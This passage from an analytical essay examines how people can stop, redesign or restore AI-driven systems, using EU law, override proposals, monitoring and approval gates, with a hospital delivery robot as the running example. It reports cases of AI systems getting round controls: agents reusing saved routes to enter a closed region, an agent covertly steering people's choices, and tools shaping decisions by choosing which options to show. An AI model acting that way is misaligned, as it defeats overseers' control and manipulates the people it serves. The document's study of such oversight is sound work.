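Fear particularly threatens agency. The EDPS points out that operators might not override a system because its recommendation could later prove correct, and that they are free to act only if they do not expect their employer to punish them. The problem is worse for value-based overrides. An engineer can confirm that a nurse was right to stop a robot with a locked wheel, but no inspection can confirm that she was right to stop it so that patients could sleep, and she will be blamed if a medicine arrives late. The Platform Work Directive's protection against dismissal directly addresses this fear, and the overseer of a robot seems to need that protection just as much.

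Another part of the EDPS's argument applies less well to disputes over values. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that companies install an automatic system because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working. This is a serious problem when the person has to catch errors in a calculation, but the nurse can notice that six patients are awake without being better than the robot at planning routes. People may be better at overseeing what a machine is used for than how well it performs, provided that somebody asks them about it.

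### The delivery robot on the ward

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union and buys a new model of its delivery robot in 2029, when all these rules should apply. Some of the robot's software detects people so that the robot stops before it hits them. If that software relies on machine learning, it is probably high-risk, and machinery law governs it. Other software plans the robot's rounds, including those at two in the morning. A recital of the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for service efficiency or convenience from safety functions, and this description fits the planning software quite well. The law therefore regulates the planning software most lightly.

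A lawyer could argue that a planner is also a safety component, since the definition includes components whose failure endangers health, and a planner's failure might endanger a patient by delaying an urgent medicine. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on classifying such systems were still in draft in July 2026, so the answer is uncertain. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help patients much, because the planner would still be part of a machine and the duty to suspend in Article 26 would still not apply.

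#### Suspension

The hospital can suspend the night rounds for any reason, because nothing in these laws obliges it to run a robot, though its contract might require it to keep paying. The nurse can stop the robot if the hospital has given her that authority, and machinery law ensures that there is a safe way to do so. If the hospital punishes her for stopping it, she must rely on national employment law, because the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover her.

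An authority could intervene if it found that the robot endangered health. Patients need sleep to recover, so a chime could arguably endanger their health, but an official would probably hesitate to call it dangerous if it stayed within the agreed noise limit. Article 79 also covers AI systems that are not high-risk, so in principle the authority could use it to examine the planner. But it would find hardly any requirements that the planner could have breached, and Article 82, which would let it act without a breach, covers only high-risk systems.

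#### Redesign

The manufacturer can silence the chime or change the planner, but is required to only if the robot fails the safety requirements. The hospital can change the timetable through the robot's original settings. It should be more careful with the chime, which may be there to warn people that a robot is coming through the door. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard, or increases a risk, that calls for certain added protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for what they have changed. Muting the chime probably would not count as a substantial modification, but a cautious hospital would ask the manufacturer to do it.

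#### Returning the work to porters

None of these laws requires anyone to consider giving the night rounds back to porters. A 1989 directive on safety at work obliges employers to consult workers about the safety and health effects of new technology when they plan and introduce it. That consultation takes place before the robot arrives and need not cover whether a person should do the job. Article 14 would let an overseer decline to use a high-risk system in a particular case, and a porter might then carry one load of linen. But it does not require the hospital to keep enough porters on shift to do this.

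If the hospital used AI to assign night shifts according to each porter's past behaviour, the AI Act would classify the program as high-risk because of that use. The hospital would have to inform the porters beforehand, appoint competent overseers and suspend the program if it threatened the porters' rights. Under the Act, it would have none of these duties towards the porters if it gave the same shifts to a robot.

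## Two proposals for graded stops

European law gives several people the power to stop a robot but has few rules about how long a stop may last, what should happen to a half-finished task, or who may start the robot again. Two recent proposals address these gaps by dividing stops into grades. The Right-to-Override, for city systems, grades stops by who orders them and how long they last, while ARC-2, for robots, uses how abruptly the machine halts.

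### The Right-to-Override

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) addresses software that controls heating in public buildings, electricity supply and traffic lights. Such software can meet its targets while leaving older people in a cold room or stranded at a kerb. Mushkani proposes three levels of override.

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
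| 1. Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | A designated city official | Measures of equity, accessibility or service quality have crossed agreed thresholds | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

At each of these levels, a simpler program that engineers have tested beforehand takes over, rather than the service just being switched off. Traffic lights return to fixed timings with a walk signal in every cycle, and a building's heating stays between 20 and 24°C while people are inside. For the hospital's delivery robot, the equivalent would be porters making the deliveries.

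Level 1 is close to a fault-based stop, while levels 2 and 3 are value-based. At level 2, the city does much of the judging in advance, because adopting a threshold means deciding how much inequality it will tolerate. Level 3 requires more judgement at the time, because the board has to decide whether a harm is serious or lasting enough.

Even the board must cite a measure that has crossed its threshold, so people could use this procedure to object to a system's purpose only if somebody had already defined a measure for their objection.

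The main measure of equity is a ratio:

D = (harm to the protected group ÷ its normal demand) / (harm to everyone else ÷ their normal demand)

If medically vulnerable customers lost 12 per cent of their electricity in a power shortage and everyone else lost 10 per cent, D would be 1.2, Mushkani's illustrative threshold. Another illustrative threshold is 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day. Mushkani wants each city to set its own thresholds through public deliberation, because choosing them involves value judgements.

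The proposal is inconsistent about who starts an override. In its algorithm, the software switches to the fallback as soon as a measure crosses a threshold, then notifies people and begins a review. In its draft policy, any resident may request an override, but levels 2 and 3 require a decision by the city official or the board. The algorithm would act faster at night, but the policy makes it clearer who is responsible for the decision. A city could combine them by letting the software start a pause that lapses unless the official confirms it within a few hours.

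### The audit and the simulations

Mushkani pairs these powers with a "Deliberative Audit Method". Before a system goes live, engineers and community organisations agree which services need protection, then use past data and maps to see who would have lost out. The software next runs in "shadow mode", making decisions that nobody carries out, so staff can check the measures and alerts. Officials and community groups then rehearse an override in a tabletop exercise, after which the city decides whether to go ahead and publishes its reasons. After launch, every incident leads to a public report and a review that looks for causes without assigning blame.

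City practitioners and organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing helped choose the measures and rehearse the procedure. They supplied no operating data and did not endorse the thresholds.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes further pause points before a system is in use. A city would pause a project at the outset if its planners had reduced contested values to a single metric, and later if residents had no route to redress or the error rate was unacceptable for a particular group or area. Some objections to a system's purpose would be better raised at these points than through the Right-to-Override, and a pause before deployment doesn't interrupt a service that people already rely on.

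Mushkani tested the overrides in three simulations with synthetic data.

| Simulation | Without override | With override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage over 24 hours | Protected customers lose 5.61 times as much as others, relative to demand | 0.69 times as much | Other customers' losses rise from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours |
| Community centre on a cold day | Two hours of discomfort for older visitors | None | 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent more energy |
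| Traffic lights at 16 junctions | Median pedestrian wait of 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | Average vehicle delay rises from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds |

The community centre case is the closest to the hospital's problem. The centre's heating program turned the temperature down at eight in the evening, as scheduled, although older visitors stayed until ten. The override let staff tell the system that people were still there, and few would object to the 77 kilowatt-hours involved.

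The power simulation is more contentious. The override left the total shortage at about 76.5 megawatt-hours but moved about 35.5 megawatt-hours of losses from protected customers to everyone else. The resulting ratio of 0.69 means protected customers did better than the rest, since a ratio of 1 would be equal treatment. That may well be right, because a power cut is more dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment. But the threshold of 1.2 limits only the harm to the protected group. A fallback could put the entire loss on other customers and still comply, so a city would also need to decide how much extra loss those customers should bear.

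### When the time runs out

Mushkani sets time limits but no rule for what happens when they expire. If the original software resumes automatically, its operator can wait out the hold without fixing anything. If it stays off until somebody decides otherwise, a four-hour stop can become permanent without anyone having to justify it. The proposal also sets no limit on how often the same body may repeat a stop.

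The dates in Austin show why this matters, although the Right-to-Override would not have applied to Waymo because it covers only systems that a city runs or contracts for. If the school district had been able to use all three levels in turn from 20 November 2025, they would have lasted 33 days and 4 hours, until 23 December. That would have prevented the four passes in December, provided the hold covered the school run, but not the one on 12 January.

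In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recommends that emergency orders against AI agents expire after a short period unless the authority renews them on fresh evidence that they are still necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for resuming operation and who may certify that the operator has met them. The operator would then know what it had to prove, and the authority could not prolong a stop by doing nothing.

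### Permission withdrawn in the middle of a lift

Traffic lights can switch to a simpler program while traffic keeps moving, but a robot holding a person needs more care. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, consider a care robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. They work at Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems, and declare this commercial interest.

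Their central distinction is between withdrawing authority, which changes what the robot is permitted to do, and a physical stop, which changes what its motors do. A hospital can withdraw authority instantly, but if the motors stopped at the same instant, the patient might be left hanging or fall. US aviation regulators made the same distinction when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Perez describes how the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

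There is also more than one way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, so the machine stops without control.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

When a patient is in the air, a category 0 stop depends on brakes that can hold her weight without power. Category 1 avoids the jolt of a category 0 stop but depends on the same brakes once the power is off. Category 2 keeps the motors supporting her, which is safer if they work properly but more dangerous if they are faulty. Eide and Holt therefore want a risk assessment to determine the category.

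Suppose a hospital uses a value-based override to stop machines from lifting patients, because many patients find it humiliating. A robot is halfway through a lift when the decision reaches it. Eide and Holt give the order of the steps but no timings, so the times below are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The hospital withdraws permission. The robot may not begin another lift and switches to a restricted mode |
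| 1 second | It slows down and limits itself to what it needs to make the patient safe |
| 1 to 20 seconds | It lowers her to a safe position, such as back onto the bed |
| 20 seconds | It requests a qualified nurse and reports its position and the reason for the handover |
| 20 to 140 seconds | The nurse arrives and takes over |
| 140 seconds | If nobody has come, the robot makes a category 1 or 2 stop |
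| At any point | A collision or excessive force may require an immediate category 0 stop |

The patient is in a safe position by the time the robot needs anyone to answer, which matters on a night shift, when a qualified nurse may be busy. But the robot could call the nurse at the start and still carry out the other steps in order, which would save 20 seconds here and perhaps more in a difficult lift. The hospital must also decide in advance who is qualified to take over, how long the robot should wait, and what happens if no one qualified is on duty.

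"Safe position" needs a definition too. A robot that always finished the transfer could carry a patient to the wheelchair after she had asked to go back to bed. The emergency stop could also injure her. If she grabbed the bed rail in fright, the force might exceed the limit, and the robot would cut its power when she most needed support. Engineers should test the brakes with a patient's full weight before anyone relies on the emergency stop.

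This sequence would work whatever the reason for withdrawing permission. ARC-2's own triggers, however, detect departures from the robot's certified behaviour, such as collisions, a lost ability to recognise people, or several subsystems deteriorating together, and would not detect that patients feel humiliated.

ARC-2 does monitor whether a robot's surroundings have changed since certification. A ward that gradually filled with patients recovering from surgery might prompt a review of the delivery robot's certificate. But Eide and Holt treat such gradual change as a reason to recertify the robot, not to restrict it during the review, so it could keep chiming at 2 a.m. until the review ended. Their proposal is therefore a careful way to carry out a value-based override, but people would still have to start it.

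### Separate rights to restrict and to restore

Eide and Holt propose that a robot that has lost its authority should regain it gradually. At first, a person confirms every consequential action before the robot takes it. A supervised trial and an audit follow. If the hospital had revoked the robot's authorisation completely, it would also need full recertification. They argue that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems. Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service after California suspended its permits, and that example might encourage other companies to hide theirs.

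Han and Boyle (2026) go further in *From Emergence to Reversibility* and suggest that different parties should hold the right to restrict and the right to restore. A restriction would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards if an authority had approved it in advance and it was limited to a specified risk. Restoration would need new evidence and independent approval. They offer this as "a default for debate" and write about groups of cooperating software agents, not single robots.

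Their reason is that stopping needs less evidence than restarting. Suppose, for example, that running a defective service for an hour does 100 units of harm, while an hour's stop does 5. If p is the probability of a defect, stopping is better whenever 100p is greater than 5, or p is above 5 per cent. Restarting the service therefore requires at least 95 per cent confidence that the defect has gone.

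The result depends on the stop causing little loss. If the hour's stop caused a loss of 60 because the robot was carrying antibiotics, stopping would make sense only when p was above 60 per cent, and people would need more evidence to stop the service than to restart it. The default suits a late-night linen run much better than a hospital's only means of moving urgent medicines.

Requiring independent approval makes most sense when the party that would otherwise restart the service profits from it. Waymo judged its own school-bus fix sufficient, and its cars then passed more school buses. Stopping and restarting a service may not always require two separate bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX and let it return 20 months later, after requiring specific corrections to every aircraft before its next flight. The new evidence seems to have mattered more than a change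 of decision-maker, although the agency, unlike the manufacturer, was not selling the aircraft.

It is harder to require new evidence when people object to a robot's purpose. A hospital could ask patients whether a redesigned lift still felt humiliating, but no test can settle the objection of residents who want pavements kept for people. Restoring the robot then requires a new decision by someone entitled to make it, such as a council vote, with reasons that people can challenge.

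Han and Boyle also point out that a restriction can stop working without anybody removing it. In their example, a supervisor closes a region to deliveries by withholding new routes. But the software agents have since learned to save old routes and share them through repaired communication links, so vehicles keep entering the region even though every agent stays within its permissions. The supervisor needs a control closer to the vehicles' movement, such as a gate that releases a vehicle only with current authorisation for that region. Similarly, a hospital could have a ward door check a robot's permission each time, instead of relying on a deleted route to keep the robot out.

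Under both proposals, a restriction would be adequate only if it kept the risk of the prohibited effect below a ceiling and useful service above a minimum. Switching everything off always keeps the risk below the ceiling but never provides the minimum service. Somebody has to set both limits, and that choice determines whose risk and whose service count.

### Where each design could fail

Perez, a law professor, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a system sound like only an engineering problem, when it is also an institutional one. His framework has four questions: what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Each exposes a different weakness in these designs.

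| Question | Right-to-Override | ARC-2 | Separate rights to restrict and restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The control program, provided that the fallback still works | The robot, provided that its brakes and the handover work | The prohibited effect, until the system finds another route to it |
| Who may stop it? | An operator, an official or a board, which may act too slowly | Unsettled between provider and deployer | A supervisor, but the independent approver might delay restoration |
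| What evidence is enough? | A measure past its threshold, so unmeasured harms are missed | A departure from certified behaviour, so wrong goals are missed | Less for a stop than for a restart, which is risky if the stop is costly |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Residents may request a stop, but officials and the board decide | Mainly engineers and certifiers, with no set role for patients | The supervisor and approver, with the role of affected people undecided |

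Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database. He had two language models classify them independently and resolved disagreements under rules fixed in advance. He kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. In 632 of the cases without a stop, one had been possible but some element was missing. In 506 of those 632, the missing element was legal or institutional authority. For physical harms, however, it was the technical means in 51 of 64 cases.

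The database collects things that went wrong, so these figures leave out many stops that prevented harm. Eighteen of the 51 cases also involved no moving machine, only chatbots whose users came to physical harm. Still, the pattern suggests that a civic board's authority over a robot may be of little use if nobody has equipped the robot to stop safely. The Right-to-Override and ARC-2 would therefore work better together, with the board deciding whether to suspend a robot and ARC-2's sequence bringing it to rest.

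### Too many people with a switch

If any resident could stop a service, it might hardly ever run. The Right-to-Override avoids this by letting everyone make a request but allowing only a few people to act on it. California introduced a similar arrangement for its oil refineries after a fire in 2012. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one.

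A stop that anyone can use can still be manageable. Perez reports that a British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. These delays are a nuisance but hardly a reason to remove the alarms. On many trains, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform where passengers can get out safely. A hospital could similarly let patients raise an objection that a nurse must answer promptly, without letting every patient halt every delivery.

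People may also fail to use a switch they have. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This suggests that giving people the authority to stop a machine achieves little unless they know they have it, though a single rescue cannot prove that the campaign worked. Training is not always enough either, since pilots often continue an unstable landing approach when the rules require them to go around.

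### Strategic stops

People may stop a system for reasons that have little to do with the harm they cite. A rival company could encourage complaints about a delivery fleet, or an official could pause a service just before an election. Mushkani recognises the risk of "strategic overrides" but leaves safeguards for later work. Public notices and annual statistics would help expose a pattern of misuse, though probably only after several stops.

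Repeated holds are harder to prevent. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, so the department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later held that the original ruling had covered only the first order. A civic board could follow one 30-day hold with another under a slightly different heading. Requiring new evidence for any further hold on substantially the same grounds would prevent most such repeats.

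Operators can behave strategically too. A power company could keep its disparity ratio at 1.19 indefinitely, or argue for a threshold that its system would never reach. Outsiders could fake the signals that trigger a stop. Eide and Holt warn that false readings could force a robot into a dangerous halt or conceal a real problem, and they propose redundant monitors that check one another. Orders from people should be treated with the same caution, because it is easy to sabotage a robot that stops for anyone who claims to be the manager.

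### Harm from the stop itself

A stop can also make a system more dangerous. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by air brakes that depended on a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters sensibly shut it down, in line with railway instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

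Tested fallbacks are the best feature of the Right-to-Override in this respect, because they force people to plan how they will work while the system is stopped before they need to. But a fallback can go out of date. A hospital that tested its porters' night rota in January may have laid off half the porters by June, so it should repeat the test whenever staffing changes.

Some harms from a stop build up slowly. Perez notes that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico during the moratorium and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although a court had blocked the first order within weeks. A pause on meal deliveries, like the one Glendale considered, would harm the public much less, but a small company might not survive it either. The length of a stop therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the decision to begin it.

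### The lack of field trials

None of these designs has been tested in a published field trial. Mushkani's simulations show possible drawbacks of the fallbacks, but the reduction in disparity follows almost directly from the design, because the fallback for power cuts limits disparity. Mushkani proves that the disparity ratio cannot exceed this limit while such a fallback is running. The simulations don't test whether officials would dare to use their authority, whether a board could meet in time, or how often either would be wrong.

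Even less evidence supports ARC-2. Eide and Holt report no simulation of their own and acknowledge that they lack the data to set thresholds or time limits. Han and Boyle offer a research agenda. One of its experiments would give copies of the same system different memories and permissions, issue the same restriction to each, and compare how much prohibited activity and useful service remained.

A city could begin with a six-month trial that gave no one new power to stop its traffic lights. The lights would stay under normal control while the city recorded each time a measure crossed its threshold. It could send each case to the official and the board as if it were live, then note what they decided and how long they took. If the board needed five weeks to decide, the city would know that a 30-day hold was unsuitable. If the threshold for pedestrian waits was crossed every afternoon, the lights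 would need a redesign more than a pause.

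## Dividing the work between people and AI tools

An override consists of several tasks that need different abilities and carry different risks, so a city or a hospital can give some of them to software without giving up its override authority. For example, if a civic board takes five weeks to decide on a 30-day hold, its members may be spending most of that time collecting evidence. An AI tool could probably do much of the collecting in a night and leave the decision to the board, though whoever collects the evidence can also influence the decision.

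### Seven steps

In a full override, somebody notices an effect, gathers evidence, sets out the options, chooses one, carries it out and checks the result. Somebody may later return the robot to its old work.

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a loop of observing, thinking and acting. Overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene and then monitor the effects. The loop has no separate step for returning a system to operation, but such a step is worth adding because lawmakers tend to neglect it. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gives a complete account of when it may run again.

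The loop runs at different speeds in different parts of an organisation. In what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer, a person watches the system at work and corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a nurse pauses the delivery robot at 2 a.m. In the systemic layer, people study records from days or weeks of operation and then change the system, the task or the organisation around it. Engineers who change the robot's chime and managers who bring back porters work in this layer. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties.

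These layers need to exchange information. If nurses pause the robot every night for a month and nobody tells the managers, the robot won't be redesigned. An AI tool can easily count the pauses, and the hospital could have it add the robot to the operations manager's agenda after five pauses in a week.

### The delivery robot, step by step

Suppose the hospital has a committee of patients, nurses and managers that sets the robot's priorities. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work, with who should lead each step and why.

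| Step | Suspension | Redesign | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Night nurse: she can see who is awake | AI tool: some patterns appear only in the combined records of all wards | Porters: they know which parts of the work the delivery records leave out |
| Gather evidence | AI tool: it can list at once what is on the trolley and who needs it | AI tool: it can match months of chimes, complaints and delivery times | AI tool: it can estimate hours, delays and costs for many rotas |
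| Frame the options | Night nurse: there are few options and no time for a meeting | AI tool: it can draft and simulate many changes, and people can add others | Operations manager and porters: they know which rotas people could really work |
| Decide | Night nurse: the stop is short and she can answer for it | Committee: the choice sets a priority for every ward | Hospital management, after talks with the porters' union: the choice changes people's jobs |
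| Carry out | AI tool: on terms the committee has approved, it can hold the next run immediately | Manufacturer's engineer: she must answer for the robot's safety after the change | Shift manager: she can hear objections and deal with absences |
| Check | Night nurse: she can see whether patients sleep and medicines arrive | AI tool: it can compare many nights before and after the change | Porters and nurses: they notice strain and missed jobs |
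| Restore | Ward manager: her patients will bear the noise again | Committee: it set the priority that the redesign had to meet | Management and the union: porters may lose the work a second time |

AI tools lead a third of these steps, mostly those that involve large amounts of data or need a very fast response. Another hospital might reasonably fill in some cells differently. One with no nurse on the ward at night, for example, would have to rely more on a tool to notice problems.

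#### Carrying out a stop

A tool may carry out a stop that people have authorised in advance, because they have already made the value judgement. The rule ends the rounds when the chime wakes more than two patients, so the tool only has to detect whether that has happened.

The tool will sometimes misjudge when to stop the robot. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer accumulates cues until they have enough evidence to step in. Suppose the chime wakes more than two patients on 10 nights out of 100, and a tool with a microphone detects nine of those nights but also raises a false alarm on nine of the other 90. It would stop the robot on 18 nights, half of them needlessly, and miss one bad night. The hospital might well accept these errors, since a needless stop means a porter has to fetch some linen, while a missed night means several patients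 lose sleep. It should not accept them if the trolley might hold antibiotics, so the tool should check the load before stopping the robot.

Speed is the other reason to use a tool here. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to end the run. A monitor with permission to halt the run could have removed most of the delay. The agent was software rather than a robot, but a hospital manager asleep at home could easily take as long to stop a robot.

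The authorisation has to cover both when and how the robot stops, as it did for the care robot halfway through a lift. The tool should either hold the delivery robot before its next run or send it somewhere safe, and leave emergency braking to the robot's own safety system.

Stopping a system can also affect more people than intended. Perez describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, if the delivery robot's software can't exclude a single ward, an order to stop deliveries there so that six patients can sleep will stop deliveries to the whole hospital.

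#### Drafting and simulating a redesign

An AI tool can simulate hundreds of timetables and chime settings without waking anyone before an engineer installs one. The risk is that by ranking the results, the tool also decides which values take priority.

Suppose a quieter chime would still wake two patients a night but delay no deliveries, while keeping the robot off the ward until six would wake nobody but delay 30 deliveries. If the tool counts a woken patient as equal to 10 late deliveries, it will favor the quieter chime, with a burden of 20 against 30. If it counts a woken patient as 20 late deliveries, the chime's burden rises to 40 and the tool will favor the later start. The committee might never learn that the choice depended on this weighting. It would be better for the tool to report both effects and the break-even point, 15 late deliveries per woken patient, and let the committee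 decide whether a patient's sleep is worth more than that.

A tool can also influence the decision by leaving options out. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) distinguishes the authority to select options from the authority to act on them. In its model, a tool shows people a subset of the admissible options. If the tool alone controls that subset, it can exclude options, rank them or shape the reasons it gives for each, even when people can veto any action. For example, a tool the hospital built to improve the robot's delivery times might offer six chimes and three timetables but not the option of ending the night runs.

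*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. If the tool writes the list of options and the committee always picks from it, the committee keeps its formal authority but loses much of its real authority. The hospital can reduce this risk with little effort by requiring every list to include the option of ending the service and giving the work to porters, and by having the tool report which options it rejected and why. Committee members should also be able to add an option and have the tool simulate it.

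#### Estimating the effects of reallocation

A tool can estimate how many porters the night runs would need, how late the linen would be and what the change would cost. These are mostly questions of fact, and the hospital can later compare the estimates with what happened.

But the estimates can include only what the records contain. If a porter delivering linen notices a confused patient trying to climb out of bed, no delivery record will show it, and the estimate will give that part of the work no value. Porters therefore need to see the estimate before anyone acts on it. Also, a manufacturer that supplies both the robot and the tool has a reason to make porters look expensive.

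### The contested steps

The hardest steps to assign are choosing which value has priority and approving restoration. The table assigns both to people, because changing priorities commits others to a contested choice, and someone must be accountable for it. There is, however, a serious case for giving AI tools a larger role.

People may do worse when they insist on deciding for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a multi-party negotiation could use AI in several ways, including as an adviser that made suggestions but left the choice to them, or as a delegate that acted for them. More participants preferred the adviser (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), although the delegate produced the largest gains. The paper suggests that people may have disliked losing their autonomy. It also offers a simpler explanation, that participants had little reason to trust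 the AI because the instructions left out how well it performed.

A supporter of AI tools could add that human approval is often a formality. If a tired manager accepts whatever the software suggests, her signature slows the decision and makes her easy to blame. The hospital might do better to admit that the tool decides, then audit it properly. This seems right for many routine decisions, such as which lift the robot takes.

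It is less convincing for priorities. The negotiation had an agreed measure of success, but the members of a hospital committee disagree about how to define it. According to *Behavioural feasible set*, the economist Wouter Dessein found that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person who delegates. Until the committee decides how much sleep matters, it has no settled preference to compare with the tool's. The negotiators were also mostly choosing for themselves, while the committee chooses for patients who may never have heard of it.

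*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents in everyday life and work, found that participants distinguished how much work an AI should do from who should keep authority over consequential decisions. The study recommends letting people delegate the execution and set points where the AI needs their approval. These findings are about preferences and don't show that such an arrangement produces better results. But the wishes of the people affected matter more to the question of who has the right to decide than to a factual question such as which timetable is faster.

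The case for using tools is stronger when restoring a service. If a nurse pauses the robot until seven in the morning, it can start again at seven without anyone's approval. The committee could also set a measurable condition, such as three nights of trial runs with the chime below a certain volume at the bedside, and let a tool restart the service once the robot meets it. A person should approve the restart if patients may still find a redesigned robot disturbing, or if only the manufacturer vouches for it. Han and Boyle's separate right to restore would be useful in those cases.

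### When people have authority but do not use it

The table assumes that the people in it would really exercise their judgement, and there is evidence that people with formal authority often don't.

A pilot can abort an unstable landing approach, for example one that is too fast or too high, and try again. This is called a go-around, and airlines typically require one if the approach is still unstable at a specified height. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), a study of John F. Kennedy airport in New York, quotes an earlier finding that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. The rate is this low even though pilots are highly trained, have the authority to abort, have a written rule to follow and have their own lives at stake.

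This figure is second-hand, and its weight depends on which flights the original source counted and how it defined "unstable", since airlines set their own criteria. Some pilots may also have judged correctly that they could land safely, and a go-around has its own risks and costs. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, pilots would be ignoring the rule in most of the cases it covers. A nurse who wants to stop a working robot has even less guidance than these pilots.

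People may also make a decision that somebody else has in effect made for them. Pistillo and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the time, people in a recent trial chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. This figure is also second-hand, and their one-sentence summary gives neither the number of participants nor the choices they faced. People choosing at random would have picked the favoured option half the time if there were two options, but only a tenth of the time if there were ten. The most useful comparison would be how often people chose the same option when their agent favoured a different one. Without that comparison, the trial is a reason for a hospital to test its own committee, but not to assume that the tool in effect makes six in seven of the committee's decisions.

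The go-arounds suggest that people may not act, and the trial suggests that when they do, they may be following someone else's preference. Requiring a signature would solve neither problem.

### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes on the difficulty of checking automatic systems, explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper on industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable. But they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong.

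An operator who rarely runs the process by hand gradually loses the skill to do so. Yet she needs more skill than before, because she takes over only when conditions are unusual. The rest of the time she has to watch a system that nearly always works, and people are poor at staying alert for rare events. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

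Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, and cite a 2025 study of this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

The ironies apply to some of the hospital's skills more than others. A nurse will not forget how to tell whether a patient is awake, but after three years of robot deliveries, few people may remember how the porters organised the night runs. Similarly, a committee that has only ever chosen from a tool's list of options may struggle to write its own. The committee could list the options without the tool once or twice a year, and the porters could do the night runs for one week in each season. Both would waste some time in the short run, but they would help the hospital keep a realistic alternative to the robot.

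### Approval gates and lasting orders

Engineers can at least make sure that a robot waits for permission and that an order remains in force. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a software layer between a robot and the AI agent planning its actions, using a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. In a workspace shared with people, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with human approval and some without. The layer blocked every unapproved high-risk request. When the researchers removed the approval check, all of those requests went ahead.

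This shows that the gate worked, but no human judgement was involved because the researchers simulated the approvals at random. They acknowledge this and leave tests with real people for later. The perfect score also follows almost directly from the design, since the gate's function is to refuse any request that lacks approval.

Their other results show that approval before an action is not enough, because conditions can change once the robot is moving. Methods that only checked requests beforehand detected none of the violations that arose during a task. The full system detected about 61 per cent of them, but only 25 per cent of the cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it monitored for this only in the setting where robots and people share a space. Making the monitor more sensitive raised the overall detection rate to 96 per cent, at the risk of more false alarms. So a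 nurse who lets the delivery robot onto the ward still depends on its sensors if a patient steps into the corridor.

An order also has to last, but a robot whose planner is a language model may lose track of it as new information accumulates. In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having operators fill in a form with fixed fields, such as which robot an order covers and how long it applies. The software puts the order at the start of every prompt, where the model can read it but can't change or delete it.

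One study tested nine language models in simulations of several robots sharing tasks. When the operator redirected a robot after an urgent task appeared, six models completed more tasks than they did without the order, and one did equally well. The other two dropped from 80 per cent of tasks to 17 per cent and zero. The comparison was with models that received no order, so it doesn't show that giving the order through a form works better than giving it in a plain sentence. A model that can't delete an order can still carry it out badly, which is another reason to have the ward door check the robot's permission.

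The expiry rules also need care, because some orders in this design end automatically when the job they apply to is complete. If the hospital attached the nurse's order to one night's deliveries, the robot would return the next night without anyone deciding to restore it.

### Requirements for the people who decide

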